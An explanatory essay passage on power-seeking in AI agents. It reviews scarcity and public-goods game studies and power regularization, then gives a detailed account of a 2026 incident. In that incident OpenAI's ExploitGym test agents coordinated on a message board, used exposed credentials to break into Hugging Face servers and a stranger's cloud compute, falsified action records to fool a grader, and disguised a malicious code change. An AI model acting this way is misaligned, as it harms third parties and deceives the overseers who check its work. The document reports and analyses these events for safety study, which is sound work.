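Scarcity alone was not enough to make language models attack, since five of the eight never did. Masumori and Ikegami say that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. In longer runs with renewable energy and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared a lot and attacked only occasionally.

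GPT-4o's lower rate in the "game" version is weak evidence for Masumori and Ikegami's interpretation that its attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. GPT-4o may also have been imitating a familiar kind of story, in which two starving strangers have a chance to kill, until the extra sentence turned it into a different kind of story.

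In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from across a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o went ahead in only a third of trials, compared with every trial when the path was safe. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. Those three prioritized the task over survival, as instrumental convergence predicts when death doesn't prevent success.

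A more general problem is that the rules told the agents that they could kill a neighbour and what they would get for it. The experiments can therefore measure how readily a model chooses violence from a list, but not whether it would think of violence, or look for a way to commit it, in a job where nobody had suggested it. The lists also leave out most of what restrains rivals elsewhere, such as courts, outside allies, a reputation beyond the game, or a partner worth more alive. They leave out dangerous options too. An agent in Gathering, for example, can't break into the computer that runs the game. Finally, the victims are other programs in a fictional world, so a model that would never rob a person might attack them because it treats the attack as harmless.

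So these games are better for testing whether scarcity or wording affects behaviour than for estimating how often a deployed model would take something that people need.

### Does more reasoning make models greedier?

Economists often study selfishness with a public-goods game. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and can pay any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone pays in all 10, each player ends up with 20. If one player keeps her 10 while the others pay in all of theirs, she ends up with 25, which is 5 more than if she had paid in, and each of the others ends up with 15, which is 5 less.

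*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models that reason step by step with models that don't, in this game and others. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, cooperated less than GPT-4o. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning models tended to become free-riders, who benefit from the pot without paying into it.

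The evidence from 2026 on how reasoning affects cooperation is mixed. Rehm cites *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation in four such games, as further evidence that more capable or better-reasoning models cooperate less. But in Rehm's own fishery, longer reasoning helped more groups survive. In the energy game, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

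One explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the choices that benefit it most, as larger networks did for Leibo and colleagues' agents. An agent gains by keeping its tokens in a single public-goods game, but in a fishery it gains from restraint if the others show it too. This would explain why the effect differs between games, but not why two of the three models gained nothing in the energy game. In most of these experiments, reasoning also used up none of the agents' resources. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a test world where every word an agent generates uses up the budget it needs to keep running.

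### Training agents to limit one another's power

Designers could also change the goals agents learn, rather than the supply or the instructions. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Li and Dennis trained agents on a mixture of the task reward and a penalty for power. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) explains that they measure others' power over an agent by how much it would expect to lose if they turned against it for a few steps.

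Suppose two cooks deliver 10 soups an hour when one chops and the other cooks, but only 2 if one sabotages the other. If each makes whole soups alone, they deliver 8, or 7 with a saboteur. The power at stake is the number of soups lost to sabotage, which is 8 in the first arrangement and 1 in the second. If the training penalty is 0.1 per soup at stake, working together scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 and working apart scores 8 − 0.1 = 7.9, so the cooks work together. At a penalty of 0.5, the scores are 6 and 7.5, so they work apart and give up two soups an hour for safety.

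Li and Dennis developed two training methods that led agents to arrangements with less power in several small worlds and two versions of the cooking game Overcooked. One method is simpler, but the other works better when the penalty is very small. How much task reward the agents give up depends on the size of the penalty and how much they gain by relying on each other.

The experiments tested the methods only on agents that shared a goal. Power matters most between rivals, and there the penalty could backfire. It teaches an agent to avoid being in others' power but doesn't discourage it from gaining power over them. In Gathering, the surest way to escape a rival's power is to knock it out of the game. Similarly, a person with an off switch has a lot of power over an AI system, so a system trained on this penalty alone could have a new reason to keep people away from the switch. To protect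 the weaker party, the penalty would have to count the power an agent holds over others.

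## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

Masumori and Ikegami's agents attacked only after learning from the rules that they could and what they would get for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. Nobody had suggested this to the agents, and their instructions ruled it out.

Two long accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. It uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what they did and why. This evidence helps to answer four questions: what the agents' task was, what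 they took and from whom, whether taking it served the task, and whether they wanted more than the task needed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each was given a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken in. The instructions said that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents, without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most they could do. It meant to isolate them from one another and from most of the internet.

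Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the flag. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and that it could leave them messages there. It asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

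The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their actions and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to make a false success look genuine. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, while others tried to falsify the record or interfere with the grading.

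The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they might learn there how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the message board. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and gained administrator access to part of its systems.

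Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and realised the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents broke into a company because they expected a check that did not exist. OpenAI had never set it up, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. An agent can therefore seek power that is useless to it if it wrongly believes it needs that power.

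### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly seeking information about the grader. They had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each attacker.

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
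|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to get information about the grader, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these figures carefully. A better argument for their reading is that many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

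On either account, the break-in was a means of passing the test. An agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When other agents searched and found no connection, the coordinating agent seems to have lost interest, though its run also ended soon afterwards.

The 66 agents that wanted credentials or infrastructure are more relevant to instrumental convergence. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something useful once they were inside. This is how one would expect an agent to treat power in the broad sense, since power is worth having even before the agent knows how it will use it. They also took over computing power that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet, and kept files in a stranger's account at another company.

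Some agents also gained influence over others. The coordinator, which nobody at OpenAI had put in charge, issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with it.

The agents sought more than the task required. They needed nothing from Hugging Face to pass, and even if the grader had existed, much of what they collected might not have been useful.

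### Agents that gave up their own runs

Self-preservation fits the record less well. Many agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the others. In one experiment, a volunteer had to disable its own target program to see whether a modified version would replace it. If the replacement failed, the volunteer had almost no chance of completing its task. Another agent told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer did.

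Another agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, but it had already seen its flag and expected the grader to disqualify it for that. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Once the coffee robot could no longer deliver the coffee, it wouldn't resist being switched off either. But it would have no reason to help other robots with their errands, and these agents did help each other. Wijk and colleagues found only a few cases of agents trading favours, and didn't notice any agents leaving the work to others. Many agents wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective".

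This habit may have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together using a special tool, and believes that they learned to cooperate even when the tool wasn't available. The key collector similarly went wrong by continuing to do something that had been useful in training. If OpenAI is right, the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't simply maximising their own scores, and their harmless-sounding goal of cooperating with one another made them more dangerous because they cared too little about anyone else.

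### What the victims lost

Hugging Face still has the code and data that the agents copied. In that respect, the theft was less rivalrous than if an assistant had cancelled a stranger's booking to make room for its own user. But control over who can read a private file is rivalrous, because the agents could gain it only if Hugging Face lost it.

OpenAI suffered a more obvious loss on 4 July, when agents in an earlier run of ExploitGym used an internal service so heavily that it stopped working. The agents lost the use of it too, so this was closer to depleting a shared resource than to an attack.

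The agents sometimes asked for data before taking it. On 10 July, some of them requested access to private datasets, and a few requests succeeded. Other agents got no answer, or wanted data they had no way to request. The next morning, one agent found a way to extract data without permission, and hundreds of others soon joined in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would behave similarly, since it trades only while trading gains it more than force would. The requests weren't always honest, either, and one agent chose a stolen account for its request because that account looked more established.

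Most of the agents seem to have understood the rules. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents' scruples changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account and ask for data. But over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to. Unlike the scruples of Thorstad's agents, theirs rarely stopped them from doing what they thought would be useful.

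At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always aimed to fool the automated grader. The researchers found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent wrote a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

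### Smaller cases at OpenAI

OpenAI reviewed its records and found that for months agents had been taking things they weren't supposed to have. Some of these cases occurred during training and were unrelated to testing how well a model could hack.

| Task | What the agent took | From whom | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do work that depended on a missing protein file | Use of an exposed Hugging Face login, to look for the file | A Hugging Face user | It needed the file, which it couldn't otherwise find |
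| Recreate a software library without seeing the original | A copy of the original | OpenAI | No, it could have compared the two libraries' outputs |
| Publish a post that showed a particular time | Full control of the machine | OpenAI | Yes, the agent had no permitted way to set the time |
| Complete ExploitGym tasks in late June | Administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI | No, the task was to break into a different program |

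In the library and post examples, the agents earned a reward for what they did, so training made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their task more and more often during part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

In this case the developer was rewarding the behaviour without noticing, which is a problem for Thorstad's reply that developers watch the results of training and discard systems that behave badly. It is unclear how much of the July attack came from those rewards, because there was no matching model trained without them.

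On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced unusual traffic to agents taking ExploitGym, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Later agents can also use what earlier agents gained. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain administrator access, and then took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. An investigator who looked only at the later agents' task would have underestimated what they could do.

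### Was it a rehearsal for a takeover?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He argued that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals while people have as little chance of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the odds of a takeover at roughly even, though he said any such number is a subjective opinion. In his introduction to the published lectures, Rob Wiblin says Christiano was speaking as an individual, not for OpenAI.

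According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures, Paul Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle". BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that a month earlier he had called the harm from such incidents very small in scale. He thought it might become irreversible with much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

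The missing parts are most of the difference between what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit and the catastrophic version. The agents sought access to computers because it might help them pass a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to control people.

But the attack was a poor test of whether the agents would come to see people as obstacles, because hardly anyone got in their way at its height. They did treat automated security checks as obstacles, and looked for ways around them. After Hugging Face locked them out, a few noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and either waited or told the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the main coordinators had already stopped running, and other agents gained administrator access to the internal service at OpenAI that same day.

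OpenAI calls the attack an outlier and attributes it to impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to earn a reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Good evidence suggests that impossible tasks played a large part. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

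Others think the agents were just trying too hard. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she personally considered the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so.

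That explanation is simpler, but it is also almost exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. Russell's coffee robot isn't trying to break things either. These readings differ from Christiano's mostly in what they imply will happen next. If faulty tests were the cause, OpenAI can prevent a repeat by fixing them, but if the cause was a general tendency to take whatever might help, the next attack could begin with an ordinary but difficult task.

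The earlier cases favour the second possibility. In May, an agent that was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet couldn't open some of the files it needed, and tried unsuccessfully to break through the controls on its internet access. People often give each other work that turns out to be impossible, and they will do the same with AI agents.

In one encouraging result from OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to break into other systems when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its products. This agrees with the shutdown tests, where clearer instructions made a large difference. But the reduction might not be enough for very large numbers of agents. If 5% of agents with impossible tasks would otherwise break into something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 50 break-ins for every 100,000 such agents.

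### How far to trust the record

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they were reading the same messages. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to a single observation of how AI agents behave than to 700 separate ones.

The number of agents that joined the attack is also hard to turn into a rate. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them joined. Over 90% of those already established on the message board did. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will break the rules when it has an impossible task and an opportunity, because many of the 20,000 had solvable tasks or never found the board. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied transcripts from agents that had used the board, so they can't say how many others faced an impossible task and gave up.

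The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies faked their results, escaped from a test or did something their users didn't want. So the problem extends beyond one week at OpenAI. But how alarming 44 incidents are depends on how many runs they came from, and nobody has a count of the runs in which nothing happened or of the incidents that went unnoticed.

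Most of what is known also comes from the developer. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw about 1,300 transcripts, far more access than outsiders usually get. But they had only six days at its offices, OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

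The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read them. It often adopted the agents' point of view. Its summary of the disguised change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

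Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data.

With that access, investigators could give the same model an impossible task and tell it truthfully that nobody will check how it got the flag. If it submitted the calculated flag and did not try to get into other systems, that would be strong evidence that it had attacked Hugging Face only to pass the test. If it still collected credentials, they would have to consider whether it had come to seek access for its own sake.
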